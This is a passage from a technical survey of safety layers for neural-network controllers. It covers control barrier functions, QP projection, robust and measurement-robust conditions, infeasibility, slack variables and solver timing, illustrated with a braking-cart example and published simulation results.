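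In simulated cruise control from five random starts, training through a barrier QP gave an average cost of 258.3, and training through this scaling layer gave 270.9. Model predictive control, which plans ahead at every step, had a cost of 269.3, but its solve time was 3.11 seconds, compared with 0.35 for the QP and 0.28 for the scaling layer. A network trained with penalties alone was unsafe. Adding the barrier QP after training made it safe but gave a cost of 818.2.

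### When the dynamics are not linear in the action

The barrier condition gives a QP only if the action enters the dynamics linearly. A common car model breaks this assumption because the car's heading changes at a rate proportional to $\tan u_1$, where $u_1$ is the steering angle. The barrier condition then contains $\tan u_1$, and the controller would have to solve a harder nonlinear problem at every step.

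*Safe Neural Control for Non-Affine Control Systems with Differentiable Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao, Allen and Rus, 2023) avoids this by having the layer choose the action's rate of change. One more derivative turns $\tan u_1$ into $(1+\tan^2u_1)\,\dot u_1$. The current steering angle $u_1$ is known, so the coefficient is a number and the condition is linear in $\dot u_1$. The QP chooses $\dot u$, and the controller integrates it over time to get the action. Bounds on the action also become barrier conditions. The initial action has to satisfy the original nonlinear condition. The barrier conditions can also conflict with the bounds, leaving the QP without a solution.

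In the simulated test, a car overtakes a slower one on a highway, using 100 distance readings from a laser scanner. The network learned from 200 ten-second trajectories generated by a nonlinear predictive controller. In 100 tests with 40% noise on the readings, the barrier function never fell below 0.7, so no test violated the limit. The same kind of network without the barrier layer had a minimum of −51.6. The predictive controller was also safe, but took 1.2 seconds per step, compared with 0.006 to 0.038 seconds for the new layer.

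### Invariant sets and backup plans

Instead of using a barrier function, one can obtain a safe set of actions by computing a *robust invariant set*. This is a set of safe states, each with at least one action that keeps the system in the set under every disturbance within the assumed bounds. A layer then permits exactly the actions that do this.

The cart's set is $d\ge v^2/4$ if the brake always delivers 2 m/s². If the brake might deliver as little as 1.6 m/s², the set shrinks to $d\ge v^2/3.2$, and a cart moving at 4 m/s needs 5 m to stop instead of 4 m. With the reliable brake and ten control steps per second, the cart may coast at 4 m/s from 5 m to 4.6 m and then to 4.2 m. At 4.2 m, the layer would require braking at about 1 m/s² or more, because coasting for another step would leave only 3.8 m and stopping takes 4 m. Full braking always keeps the cart in the set, so a permitted action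 always exists.

So the invariant set allows the cart to coast at 5 m, where the barrier with gains of 1 required more braking than was possible. However, the set has to be computed, which is practical for many linear systems but not for general systems with many state variables.

A *predictive safety filter* simulates the proposed action at each step, followed by a backup plan such as braking to a standstill, so it doesn't need a set computed in advance. If the whole predicted path is safe and ends in a state where the machine can remain safely, the filter permits the action. Otherwise, it changes the action or continues with the last backup plan that passed the check. For the cart with full braking as the backup, the filter permits the same actions as a check against the invariant set. A weaker backup makes the filter more restrictive. If the backup brakes at only 1 m/s², the cart at 4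 m/s has to begin braking 8 m away.

Ames and colleagues turn a backup plan into a barrier function. They define $h(x)$ as the smallest safety margin that the machine would reach if it followed the backup from state $x$. For the cart and full braking, this is the distance left after stopping, $h=d-v^2/4$. Its derivative is $-v-vu/2$, which already contains the action, so the barrier condition with a gain of 1 is

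$$u\ \le\ -2+\frac{2h}{v}.$$

At 5 m and 4 m/s, $h=1$ and the limit is −1.5. Everywhere in the safe set, the limit is at least −2, which the brake can deliver. The constraint is again a linear inequality, so a QP layer can enforce it and provide gradients, unlike a check that returns only yes or no. A formula for $h$ exists only in simple cases. Otherwise, the controller has to simulate the backup and estimate the gradient of $h$ numerically, which takes a lot of computation when the state has many variables. Engineers can also search for a polynomial $h$ by computer, as they have done for lane keeping.

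### Guaranteeing stability instead of safety

Engineers often want a system to return to a resting point after a disturbance. A *Lyapunov function* $V(x)$ is zero at that point and positive everywhere else. If $\dot V\le-aV$ for some $a>0$, the system approaches the point exponentially. This condition is linear in the action for the same reason that the barrier condition is.

In *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*, Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020) project a network's output onto the actions that satisfy this condition under the worst disturbance within a known bound. For example, suppose a system has one state variable, $\dot x=x+u+w$, and the disturbance $w$ is at most half as large as $x$. At $x=3$, the worst disturbance is 1.5, so with $V=x^2$ and $a=1$ the condition is $6(3+u+1.5)\le-9$, or $u\le-6$. If the network proposes −4, the projection layer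 returns −6. Without the disturbance, −4.5 would be enough.

Classical robust control provides $V$ and a linear controller that always meets the condition, so the set of permitted actions is never empty. The set includes no separate bounds on the action, so this assumes the motors can deliver whatever the linear controller requires. If the bound on the disturbance doesn't depend on the action, the projection is a formula with a single ReLU. Otherwise, the permitted set has a curved boundary and the layer needs a solver.

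Donti and colleagues simulated five systems, first with ordinary disturbances and then with disturbances chosen to do the most damage within the bound. The table gives the average loss in each case for a policy trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, for the classical robust controller, and for PPO with the projection layer.

| System | PPO | Robust linear controller | PPO with layer |
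|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, disturbance bound independent of action | 21 / unstable | 253 / 1,009 | 33 / 2,321 |
| Synthetic, bound depends on action | 82 / unstable | 199 / 1,900 | 80 / 1,669 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 7.2 / 172 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 7.7 / 138 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
| Small power grid | 0.61 / unstable | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

With the layer, PPO did better than the robust controller under ordinary disturbances on all five systems, and it never became unstable, even during training. But stability doesn't limit the loss, and under the worst disturbances the policy with the layer did much worse than the robust controller on the power grid and the first synthetic system.

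For the pole and the quadrotor, the bound on the disturbance holds only near the resting point. The researchers therefore started each run inside a region $V\le c$ that lies entirely where the bound holds. Since $V$ always decreases, the system can't leave this region, so the region is a robust invariant set.

### Filtering an undertrained driver

A barrier QP can also correct a policy that was trained without it. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Xu, Che and Alrifaee, 2025) uses one as a filter to keep a vehicle within road boundaries of any shape. Maps describe a boundary as a chain of straight segments, and the gradient of the ordinary distance to it can jump where two segments meet. A barrier function needs a continuous gradient, so the filter uses a modified distance that blends the directions of neighboring segments.

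The filter covers the vehicle with three circles and applies one barrier condition for each pairing of a circle with a side of the road, six in all. The distance from a circle to the road edge has relative degree 2, but the filter has only one gain. It uses the first two derivatives of the distance to predict the change over the next 0.05-second step, and allows the distance to fall by at most a tenth in that step. The QP penalizes changes to acceleration 30 times as heavily as changes to steering rate, so the filter tends to steer away from the edge rather than brake.

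Xu and colleagues deliberately stopped training a driving policy before it could stay on the road reliably. They tested it on four simulated road layouts, with five 30-second runs on each. The policy hit the road boundary an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 times per run on the four layouts without the filter, and never with it. Each step took less than 25 milliseconds, which is half the time available.

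The twenty filtered runs total ten minutes of driving with a simulated model car 16 cm long. The car could accelerate or brake at 40 m/s², about four times gravity, so the filter could almost always make a strong enough correction. Xu and colleagues warn that a road that narrows abruptly could leave the QP without a solution, especially under tighter limits on the action. The filter also ignores other vehicles.

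## What the guarantee assumes

A filter that ignores other vehicles can meet its constraint at every step and still let the car hit one. The claim that a constraint layer keeps a machine safe is the conclusion of an argument with six premises:

1. The written constraint captures everything that matters.
2. The model of the machine's dynamics is right, or its error has a known bound.
3. The controller knows the state, or knows it to within a known error.
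4. In every state the machine reaches, at least one available action meets all the constraints.
5. The solver returns such an action.
6. The action arrives in time.

If all six assumptions hold and the machine starts in a safe state, it never violates the constraint. The designer is responsible for defining the constraint, and the software has to solve it correctly and on time. Even with a well-written constraint and a perfect solver, the guarantee can fail if the model or a sensor is wrong, or if the machine reaches a state with no permitted action.

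### Errors in the model

Suppose the layer's prediction of $\dot h$ can be off by up to $\varepsilon$. The layer makes the predicted rate at least $-ph$, so the true rate only satisfies $\dot h\ge-ph-\varepsilon$. The steps of the invariance proof then give

$$h(t)\ \ge\ \left(h(0)+\frac{\varepsilon}{p}\right)e^{-pt}-\frac{\varepsilon}{p},$$

and the right-hand side eventually becomes negative. Take a cart whose policy sets the speed directly, with the limit $v\le d$. If the cart always moves 0.2 m/s faster than commanded and the policy drives at the limit, a cart that starts 5 m from the wall hits it after about 3.3 seconds, at 0.2 m/s. The formula also bounds the damage, since $h$ never falls below $-\varepsilon/p$. A designer who measures $d$ from a line 0.2 m in front of the wall would have avoided the collision.

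A *robust* barrier condition includes this margin by requiring the predicted rate to be at least $-ph+\varepsilon$. The cart's limit becomes $v\le d-0.2$, so the true speed stays at or below $d$ despite the error, but a cart with no error now stops 0.2 m short of the wall.

The margin can vary with the state. *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (Li, Chen and Dimarogonas, 2026) considers a disturbance of size at most $\delta$ that adds to the action. Let $a$ be the vector of coefficients that multiply the action in the barrier condition. The margin is $\|a\|^2/\kappa(h)$, where $\kappa$ grows with $h$, so the filter is strict near the boundary and relaxed far from it. The disturbance can lower $\dot h$ by at most $\|a\|\delta$, which exceeds the margin by at most $\kappa\delta^2/4$, so the machine stays inside a slightly enlarged safe set. A smaller $\kappa$ reduces the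 enlargement but requires stronger corrections, and if $\kappa$ is too small, the actuators can't deliver them. Li and colleagues derive the exact lower limit on $\kappa$ for each state.

They tested the method on a simulated car following another that brakes from 15 m/s to a stop. The following car could brake at 6 m/s², and a disturbance of 1.2 m/s² acted on its acceleration. An earlier, hand-tuned margin sometimes required accelerations outside the car's range. The new margin stayed within the range and let the car follow more closely than any of the alternatives. However, the simulation doesn't meet the conditions of the paper's theorem. The theorem requires a sampled state within 0.1 of every safe state, which would take millions of samples in a region of this size, and the researchers used 2,000. They also assumed that $h$ changes by at most 0.2 per unit change in the state, but it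 rises by 1 for every meter of following distance.

### Proven bounds and bounds estimated from data

A robust barrier's guarantee depends on the bound $\varepsilon$. An engineer can sometimes prove this bound from physical facts, such as the heaviest load a vehicle can carry. Because such bounds cover the worst case, they can be very cautious. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) bounds how far a real machine can drift from its simulated backup plan, and notes that the resulting margin may be conservative when the plan is long or the model's parameters are very uncertain.

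The alternative is to measure the model's errors and set the margin from them. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past prediction errors into a confidence interval. The barrier condition then holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$, which is much weaker than the original guarantee. With $\alpha=0.01$ and ten control steps a second, the condition could fail once every ten seconds on average. One failure needn't cause a collision, but the invariance proof requires the condition to hold at every step.

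The controller also influences its own data, because a smaller margin lets the robot enter states where the model may be less accurate. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) presents a test that remains valid in this situation. The robot starts with a large margin and keeps a score for each smaller candidate, beginning at 1. In the paper's worked example, the tolerated risk is 10% per step. Each step multiplies a candidate's score by 1.05 if the error stays within that candidate margin, and by 0.55 if the error exceeds it. A candidate passes when its score reaches 20, which takes at least 62 steps. If a candidate's true risk stays at 10% or more, the probability that it ever passes is at most 5%.

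A pass is evidence about the past, so the method also needs a known limit on how fast the risk can grow as conditions change. The large starting margin must also be safe to begin with, so the data can only tighten a bound that someone already trusts. In the main maze experiments, the tolerated risk was 30% per step, far higher than a safety engineer would want. At that level, the paper's bound on the probability of leaving the safe set passes 97% within ten steps of the earliest possible certification, so it gives almost no assurance over a full run. To keep the contribution of per-step risk at 1% over 1,000 steps, the tolerated risk would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Certifying that with the same threshold of 20 would take roughly 300,000 steps without a single excess error.

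### Errors in the state

A perfect model doesn't help if the controller is wrong about where the machine is. Suppose the cart's sensor overstates the distance by 0.5 m. The limit $u\le d-2v$ is then too lenient by 0.5 m/s², and the layer would allow the cart to come to rest where the sensor reads zero, half a meter past the surface of the wall. If the distance can be off by 0.5 m and the speed by 0.1 m/s, a safe layer has to assume the worst of both:

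$$u\ \le\ (\hat d-0.5)-2(\hat v+0.1)\ =\ \hat d-2\hat v-0.7,$$

where hats mark the measured values. A cart with accurate sensors would now stop 0.7 m from the wall.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, generalize this correction. If the estimate $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of the true state, their condition is

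$$\nabla h(\hat x)^\top\big(f(\hat x)+g(\hat x)u\big)-\epsilon\,(L_1+L_2\|u\|)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(\hat x)).$$

The constant $L_2$ bounds how fast the action's effect on $h$ changes with the state, and $L_1$ does the same for the terms without the action. The condition includes a term with $\|u\|$ because a mistake about the action's effect does more harm when the action is large. This term also curves the boundary of the permitted set, so the layer needs a cone solver instead of a QP solver. In states where the action's effect on $h$ is weaker than $\epsilon L_2$, a stronger action reduces the margin, so the machine must be safe without any correction. A barrier function that works with perfect sensors may not meet this requirement.

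Dean and colleagues simulated a Segway that had to keep its pitch within limits, using a model trained on 800 camera images to estimate its position and pitch. The Segway left the safe set with an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside it with the robust filter, which assumed an error bound of $\epsilon=0.2$. The largest error during the robust run was 0.201, slightly over the bound, so the theorem didn't cover that run. It was probably safe because the condition is conservative. The constants in the condition were also estimated by sampling. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, later combined the method with backup plans and tested it on a real Segway with a stereo camera.

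How cautious a filter needs to be depends on how it treats the uncertainty. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared several filters on a simulated quadrotor flying around an obstacle of radius 0.25 m. The table gives results from 1,000 runs per filter with the error parameter at 0.3. In the paper's simpler planar test, that value meant position errors of up to 0.3 m in each direction.

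| Filter | Collisions | Ran out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed margin, small | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Fixed margin, large | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Action safe for every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case for motion without the action | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) uses fixed margins, which protect the original safe set when errors are small and only an enlarged set when they are larger. A filter that looks for one action safe in every possible state has trouble directly in front of an obstacle, because the vehicle might be slightly left or right of center and no single direction is a good way around from both positions.

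Rober and colleagues avoid this by taking the worst case only over the part of the condition that doesn't contain the action. This leaves a gap in the proof, but after each solve the controller can check whether the chosen action closes it. Their fastest filter replaces the worst-case calculation with a network, which has no formal guarantee. They tested this learned filter on a real robot dog whose odometry understated the distance traveled by up to 18%, and they added another 15 cm of error. The learned filter was safe in all ten trials, and the ordinary barrier in seven. With only ten trials, the learned filter's true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. The researchers had set the filter's error bound to cover both the drift and the added error.

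### When no action is permitted

At 4 m/s, a solver reports that the condition $u\le d-2v$ leaves the QP without a solution both 5 m and 3 m from the wall. At 5 m the cart could still stop in time, so the problem is the barrier, which the designer can replace. At 3 m nothing can prevent the collision, and the mistake was made earlier, in letting the cart get that close at that speed.

The backup-plan barrier $h=d-v^2/4$ separates the two states correctly. In the safe set, its limit, $u\le-2+2h/v$, never requires more than full braking, so the cart stays in the set and the QP continues to have a solution. At 3 m, $h=-1$ and the limit requires braking at 2.5 m/s², which is more than the brake can provide.

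Adding a margin for model error can make the problem infeasible again. With a margin of $\varepsilon$, the condition becomes $u\le-2+2(h-\varepsilon)/v$, which requires more than full braking whenever $h<\varepsilon$. It is better to build the barrier around the cart's worst-case braking, as in the robust invariant set $d\ge v^2/3.2$. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) similarly handles sensor error by keeping the estimated state inside a smaller set, chosen so that the true state is safe and an action within the actuator limits always exists.

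Designers can also keep the original kind of barrier and choose gains that never require more braking than the cart can provide. With gains $p_1$ and $p_2$, the cart's limit is $p_2(p_1d-v)-p_1v$. As long as $v\le p_1d$, the hardest braking it can require is $p_1v$. With $p_1=0.5$ and a separate limit that keeps the speed at or below 4 m/s, the required braking never exceeds the brake's maximum of 2 m/s². But the cart must then be at least 8 m from the wall when it is moving at 4 m/s.

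Several 2026 papers automate such checks. With one barrier condition and separate bounds on each actuator, the check at a given state is easy. If the condition fails even when every actuator is set to whichever of its bounds helps most, no action can meet it. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact feasibility test for this case and a method that finds the projection in a bounded number of steps. A controller can then distinguish a state with no permitted action from a solver failure.

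A test at the current state may come too late, as it does for the cart at 3 m. Mousavi and colleagues certify a whole region before the machine runs. For linear systems with linear limits whose conditions have a suitable structure, solving one linear program determines whether the QP has a solution at every state in the region. In their example, a point mass with five limits and a maximum acceleration of 2, the original gains left a state in which one condition required 2.6. Halving the first gain of the two position limits removed that state from the region. They could then certify the region for any shared final gain of at least 7/19, about 0.37. Sometimes no gain works, because the gain multiplies the room left before a limit, and raising it has no effect where that room is zero.

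Such a certificate still depends on the actuator model. Shi, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits*, examined $h=d-v^2/(2a_{\max})$, which is the cart's barrier for a general maximum deceleration $a_{\max}$. A quadrotor brakes by tilting, and the one they studied can turn at no more than 3.05 radians per second. If its thrust points toward the obstacle, it must turn 90° before it can start slowing down. That takes about half a second, or 2.6 m at 5 m/s, so some states that satisfy the barrier condition lead inevitably to a crash. In simulation, a planner using this barrier failed in 15% and 25% of runs in two of three scenarios.

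Shi and colleagues' own barrier also takes the previous action as input, which indicates the thrust direction. Their planner completed every run, but the barrier is cautious. At 4 m from an obstacle with the thrust pointing sideways, it allows approach speeds up to 1.32 m/s, while a simulated escape maneuver succeeded from speeds up to 8.26 m/s. The barrier also guarantees only that an escape exists now, not that the planner will find a permitted action at the next step.

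### Slack variables

Many controllers avoid infeasibility by letting the solver break the constraint at a price. As Dean and colleagues describe, the designer adds a *slack variable* $s$ to the barrier condition and a penalty to the objective:

$$\min_{u,s}\ \tfrac12\|u-\hat u\|^2+w s^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h\ge-\alpha(h)-s .$$

A large enough $s$ always exists, so the relaxed problem always has a solution. For the cart at 5 m, the relaxed limit is $u\le-3+s$. With $s=1$, the cart brakes fully, which is the correct action.

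The solver also uses the slack when the constraint could be met without it. Suppose the policy proposes $u=0$, the limit is $u\le-1$ and the brake can deliver that. The solver then minimizes $\tfrac12(1-s)^2+ws^2$, which gives $s=1/(1+2w)$. With $w=50$, the layer returns about −0.99. The violation is small, but it occurs every time the limit changes the proposal. A penalty proportional to $s$ instead of $s^2$ removes this problem if its weight is at least as large as the constraint's multiplier, which is 1 here. The multiplier grows with the size of the correction, so a weight that is large enough for one proposal may be too small for another that needs a larger correction.

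For the invariance proof, slack has the same effect as model error. If $s$ never exceeds 0.1 and the gain is 1, then $h$ never falls below −0.1. But nothing in the optimization problem limits $s$, so this bound isn't known in advance. The constraint is now soft, although the solver still enforces the relaxed version at every step. The solver also returns the value of $s$, so a controller can log it or trigger an emergency stop when it gets large. Designers should leave the actuator limits without slack, since a brake can't exceed its maximum force.

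### Safe and stuck

Even if all six premises hold, the machine may never finish its task. Suppose a policy sets a robot's velocity directly and drives it toward a goal on the other side of a round obstacle. If the robot reaches the obstacle at the point farthest from the goal, the proposed velocity points straight into it. The filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle, which here is the whole velocity, so the robot stops. Control theorists call this resting point an *undesired equilibrium*.

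Whether the robot stays there depends on the policy. Suppose the policy proposes the velocity $(-x_1,-kx_2)$ with $k>0$, where $x_1$ is the coordinate along the line from the goal through the obstacle and $x_2$ is the sideways offset. If the robot has moved around the obstacle's edge by a small angle $\theta$, its filtered velocity along the edge is about $(4-k)\theta$. For $k<4$, the robot continues around the obstacle, so the equilibrium is unstable and any small disturbance frees the robot. For $k>4$, the policy's sideways correction pulls the robot back and it stays stuck. Without the obstacle, both kinds of policy reach the goal from any starting point.

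In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) train the policy and the filter together to avoid the stable kind. They simulate the filtered system from 512 random starting points, penalize distance from the goal, and use the gradient to adjust the policy, the barrier's gain and the weights in the distance that the projection minimizes. They also constrain training so that the policy stays stable without the filter throughout training.

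With one round obstacle, a linear policy and a filter of this kind always have at least one undesired equilibrium. Some trajectories pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and the best possible outcome is a single unstable equilibrium between them. Training reached this outcome from a policy whose undesired equilibrium was stable. In a space with five elliptical obstacles and outer walls, the initial controller had three stable undesired equilibria. After training, all remaining undesired equilibria were unstable, and every sampled trajectory reached the goal without leaving the safe set.

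These experiments use linear policies to control a point in a plane, where a plot of trajectories shows most of what can go wrong. For a neural policy on a robot with many state variables, sampled trajectories could easily miss a place where the robot gets stuck. The stability constraint on training also applies only to linear systems, and Chen and colleagues leave the nonlinear case to future work.

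## Solvers that stop early and controllers that run late

A safety proof for a constraint layer is about the exact solution of an optimization problem, and it assumes that the solver returns a permitted action that reaches the machine in time. In practice, the solver stops after finitely many steps and rounds its numbers, and the machine keeps moving while the solver runs.

### Almost inside the limit

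Πnet's output satisfies the equality constraints however early the layer stops, but Grontas and colleagues can't guarantee that it satisfies the inequalities after a finite number of iterations. With the two heaters and the proposal $(3,2)$, the first iterate exceeds the limit by 2 units, and each further iteration cuts the excess to a third. The excess never reaches zero, but it falls below their test threshold of 0.001 after 8 iterations and below 0.00001 after 13. They see little benefit in reducing it beyond that level.

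After a fixed number of iterations, the size of the error still varies, because the remaining excess is proportional to how far the proposal was over the limit. Three iterations turn $(3,2)$ into a pair of settings that add up to 3.22, and $(20,10)$ into a pair that add up to 6. To control the error, a designer can restrict the proposals or let the solver run until the error is below a tolerance, though the running time then varies with the proposal.

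A tolerance is also in the same units as the constraint, so if a program states a speed limit in kilometers per second, a tolerance of 0.001 allows an error of 1 m/s. Even a very small tolerance can hide a larger violation. In *EIQP* (Wu, Xiao and Braatz, 2025), the solver controlled a simulated AFTI-16, an experimental fighter aircraft, with a tolerance of $10^{-8}$. The aircraft met its constraints when the controller planned 5 or 10 steps ahead. At 25 steps the average violation was about 0.01, because planning further ahead makes the QP's solution more sensitive to small numerical errors. A smaller tolerance would remove the violations, but the solver already took 86 milliseconds, more than the 50 milliseconds the controller had.

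### What an interrupted solver returns

Suppose the deadline arrives before the solver has finished. How bad the current iterate is depends on the type of solver.

First-order methods, including Πnet's and the one in OSQP, take many steps that each need little computation, and they usually approach the feasible set from outside. An active-set method starts with a guess about which limits the solution lies on and revises it step by step. The *primal* version starts from a permitted action and stays within the limits, so stopping it early gives an action that is safe but farther from the proposal than necessary. The *dual* version starts from the proposal and adds violated limits one at a time, so it has no permitted action until it finishes.

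Interior-point methods can also start inside the feasible set and stay there. Most software starts outside it, to avoid finding a feasible point first, and reduces the constraint error along the way. Wu and colleagues' solver does the same. The table's bounds on the number of steps come from their review of the field.

| Solver | Action if interrupted | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | Usually violates some limits | Depends on the numbers in the problem |
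| Primal active-set | Permitted, but not the closest | Exponential in the worst case |
| Dual active-set | Violates limits not yet added | Exponential in the worst case |
| Interior-point, started inside | Permitted, but not the closest | Proven bound that grows with the square root of the problem's size |
| Interior-point, started outside | May violate limits | Usually under 50, but the common version may diverge |

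Finding a permitted starting point for a general QP means solving another optimization problem, but a controller with a backup plan already has such a point. For example, if full braking is permitted, a primal method can start there and use the available time to move toward the action the policy proposed.

### From a solver error to a distance

A solver error has the same effect on safety as a model error of the same size. If a machine starts in the safe set and the solver's action misses the barrier condition $\dot h\ge-ph$ by at most $\varepsilon$, $h$ can fall to $-\varepsilon/p$ but no lower. Suppose a cart's policy sets its speed directly and $h$ is the distance from a wall. With a gain $p$ of 1 per second, an error of 0.05 m/s can put the cart up to 5 cm past the wall's surface. With a gain of 0.1 per second, the limit is 50 cm. A lower gain therefore makes the approach gentler but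 also makes the controller more sensitive to solver errors.

If the policy sets the acceleration, the error passes through two barrier conditions and the bound becomes $-\varepsilon/(p_1p_2)$. For an error of 0.05 m/s², the bound is −20 cm when both gains are 0.5 and −5 m when both are 0.1.

Tightening the constraint to $\dot h\ge-ph+\varepsilon$, as for model error, restores the guarantee but has the same drawbacks. The speed-controlled cart stops 5 cm or 50 cm short of the wall if its solver is accurate. The tightened problem may also have no solution where the original was barely feasible.

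This works only if $\varepsilon$ is a proven bound. A solver provides one if it stops because it has met its tolerance, once the engineer has converted the units, but not if it stops at an iteration cap, such as OptLayer's ten iterations. Wu and colleagues call such a cap a "cheating" answer to the timing problem because the quality of the result can vary from one problem to the next. The controller can always measure how far the returned action violates the constraint in almost no time, but this check doesn't supply a replacement for a bad action.

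### Late commands and held actions

A cart moving at 4 m/s, 4 m from a wall, can just stop in time by braking fully at 2 m/s². If the braking command arrives 100 milliseconds late, the cart travels 0.4 m before it starts braking and hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s, although the command was correct for the state the sensors had measured.

The remedy is to apply the constraint to the state the machine will be in when the command takes effect. For a cart that coasts during the delay, the barrier becomes $h=d-0.1v-v^2/4$, which requires 4.4 m at 4 m/s. If the previous command was to accelerate, the prediction has to include that acceleration. If the delay varies, the prediction has to cover the longest delay.

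A digital controller also holds each action until the next update. Suppose the speed-controlled cart drives at its limit, $v=pd$. Just after the update, $d$ has shrunk but $v$ hasn't, so the barrier condition fails. After a step of length $T$, the distance is $d(1-pT)$, so the cart still doesn't go past the wall's surface if $pT\le1$. But with $p=12$ and $T=0.1$, a cart 1 m from the wall is allowed to drive at 12 m/s and ends the step 20 cm past the surface.

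Breeden and colleagues correct for this with a stricter condition at each update:

$$\dot h_k\ \ge\ -\frac{c}{T}\,h_k+\frac12\,T\eta,\qquad 0<c\le1 .$$

Here $h_k$ and $\dot h_k$ are the values at update $k$, and $\eta$ bounds how fast $\dot h$ can fall during the step. At a time $\tau$ into the step,

$$h\ \ge\ h_k+\tau\dot h_k-\tfrac12\eta\tau^2\ \ge\ \left(1-\frac{c\tau}{T}\right)h_k+\tfrac12\eta\tau(T-\tau).$$

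Both terms on the right are nonnegative for $0\le\tau\le T$, so $h$ also stays nonnegative between updates. When the policy sets the speed, $\dot h$ is constant during a step, so no margin is needed.

The acceleration-controlled cart does need a margin. Suppose it uses the backup barrier $h=d-v^2/4$ and its engine can accelerate it at up to 2 m/s². Then $\dot h$ can fall by up to 4 m/s every second, and with ten updates a second the margin is 0.2 m/s. With $c=1$, the QP has no solution in the last 2 cm of the safe set, because full braking there only keeps $h$ constant and the corrected condition requires it to rise. Breeden and colleagues prove that short enough steps always leave a permitted action if the machine can satisfy the continuous-time condition with some fixed amount to spare everywhere in the safe set. The cart can't do that at the boundary, so the controller has to ignore the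 infeasible QP and brake fully.

The size of the margin matters in practice. Breeden and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot driving around a round obstacle with ten updates a second. An earlier formula, which lets worst-case errors compound exponentially, gave a margin of about $10^{50}$, while theirs gave 0.13. Their formula also improves faster with shorter time steps, because the strip it makes unusable shrinks with the square of the step $T$. In a corridor 0.3 units wide, the robot got through with this condition and stopped with all the others.

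*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) instead puts the condition on the predicted value of $h$ at the end of the step and adds a margin in case $h$ dips during the step. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) allows a small violation and proves that a slightly enlarged safe set stays invariant if the error from holding the action is small enough, which fast sampling can ensure. For controllers with a backup plan, *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) computes the safe set from the backup as a computer would run it, with each action held until the next update.

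### Solvers with a known number of steps

A designer can plan for a delay whose length is known. Wu and colleagues therefore built EIQP to take exactly the same number of iterations on every problem of a given size:

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{\log\big((n+1)/\epsilon\big)}{-\log\big(1-0.414213/\sqrt{n+1}\big)}\right\rceil,$$

where $n$ is the number of constraints in the solver's standard form and $\epsilon$ the tolerance. For $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, this gives 122 iterations when $n=10$ and 438 when $n=100$. An ordinary interior-point solver would probably finish sooner, but nobody could say in advance by how much.

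The same iterations also detect infeasibility. The solver works on a version of the problem with two extra scalar variables, $\tau$ and $\kappa$. If the QP has a solution, $\kappa$ shrinks to zero and $\tau$ stays positive; if it has none, $\tau$ shrinks to zero and $\kappa$ stays positive. On randomly generated infeasible problems, EIQP detected every case. OSQP missed some even with 500,000 iterations, and MATLAB's standard solver did poorly.

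In a simulated cruise-control task with a barrier condition, EIQP averaged 0.065 milliseconds per step (standard deviation 0.008), compared with 0.297 milliseconds (standard deviation 0.252) for MATLAB's active-set method. Wu and colleagues report a certified time below 0.075 milliseconds on their Mac mini. But their proof covers only the number of iterations. They measured the time per iteration, so other programs or a slow memory access could still delay a step.

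Autenrieb and colleagues' method handles one barrier condition with separate bounds on each actuator, and it also has a known maximum number of steps. It raises a single multiplier from zero, which moves every actuator in the direction that helps satisfy the condition, and holds an actuator fixed once it reaches its bound. Suppose a vehicle has two brakes with maximum settings of 1 and 2, the policy proposes no braking, and the barrier condition requires a total of 2.5. Both settings rise together until the first brake reaches its maximum of 1. The second then supplies the rest, giving $(1,1.5)$. With $n$ actuators, the method passes at most $2n$ points where an actuator starts or stops moving, or $n$ if the proposal is within the bounds.

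On 1,920 random feasible problems, the method always found the solution. MATLAB's interior-point solver failed on seven, all close to the point where even the strongest action barely meets the condition. For 32 actuators, the method took a median of 0.054 milliseconds, about a tenth of the time the general solvers took.

Rounding can make a controller misjudge whether an action satisfies a constraint, because a value computed as zero may actually be slightly negative. Autenrieb and colleagues propose interval arithmetic, which rounds outward at each operation to give a guaranteed lower bound on the true value. The controller accepts an action only if this bound is nonnegative. Otherwise it tries the action that raises the constraint value most. If that action fails too, the controller reports the problem as infeasible if it can prove this, and as unresolved if it can't. An unresolved problem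 may well have a solution, but the controller shouldn't act as if it had found one.

The published benchmark used ordinary residual checks instead of this stricter test. Autenrieb and colleagues state that their certificate covers only the numbers stored in the computer, not errors in the model, the state estimate or the actuators. It also doesn't cover the motion between updates or prove that a permitted action will exist at the next one. They also note that the bound on the number of steps doesn't limit running time. Bounding that would require analyzing the compiled program on its processor.

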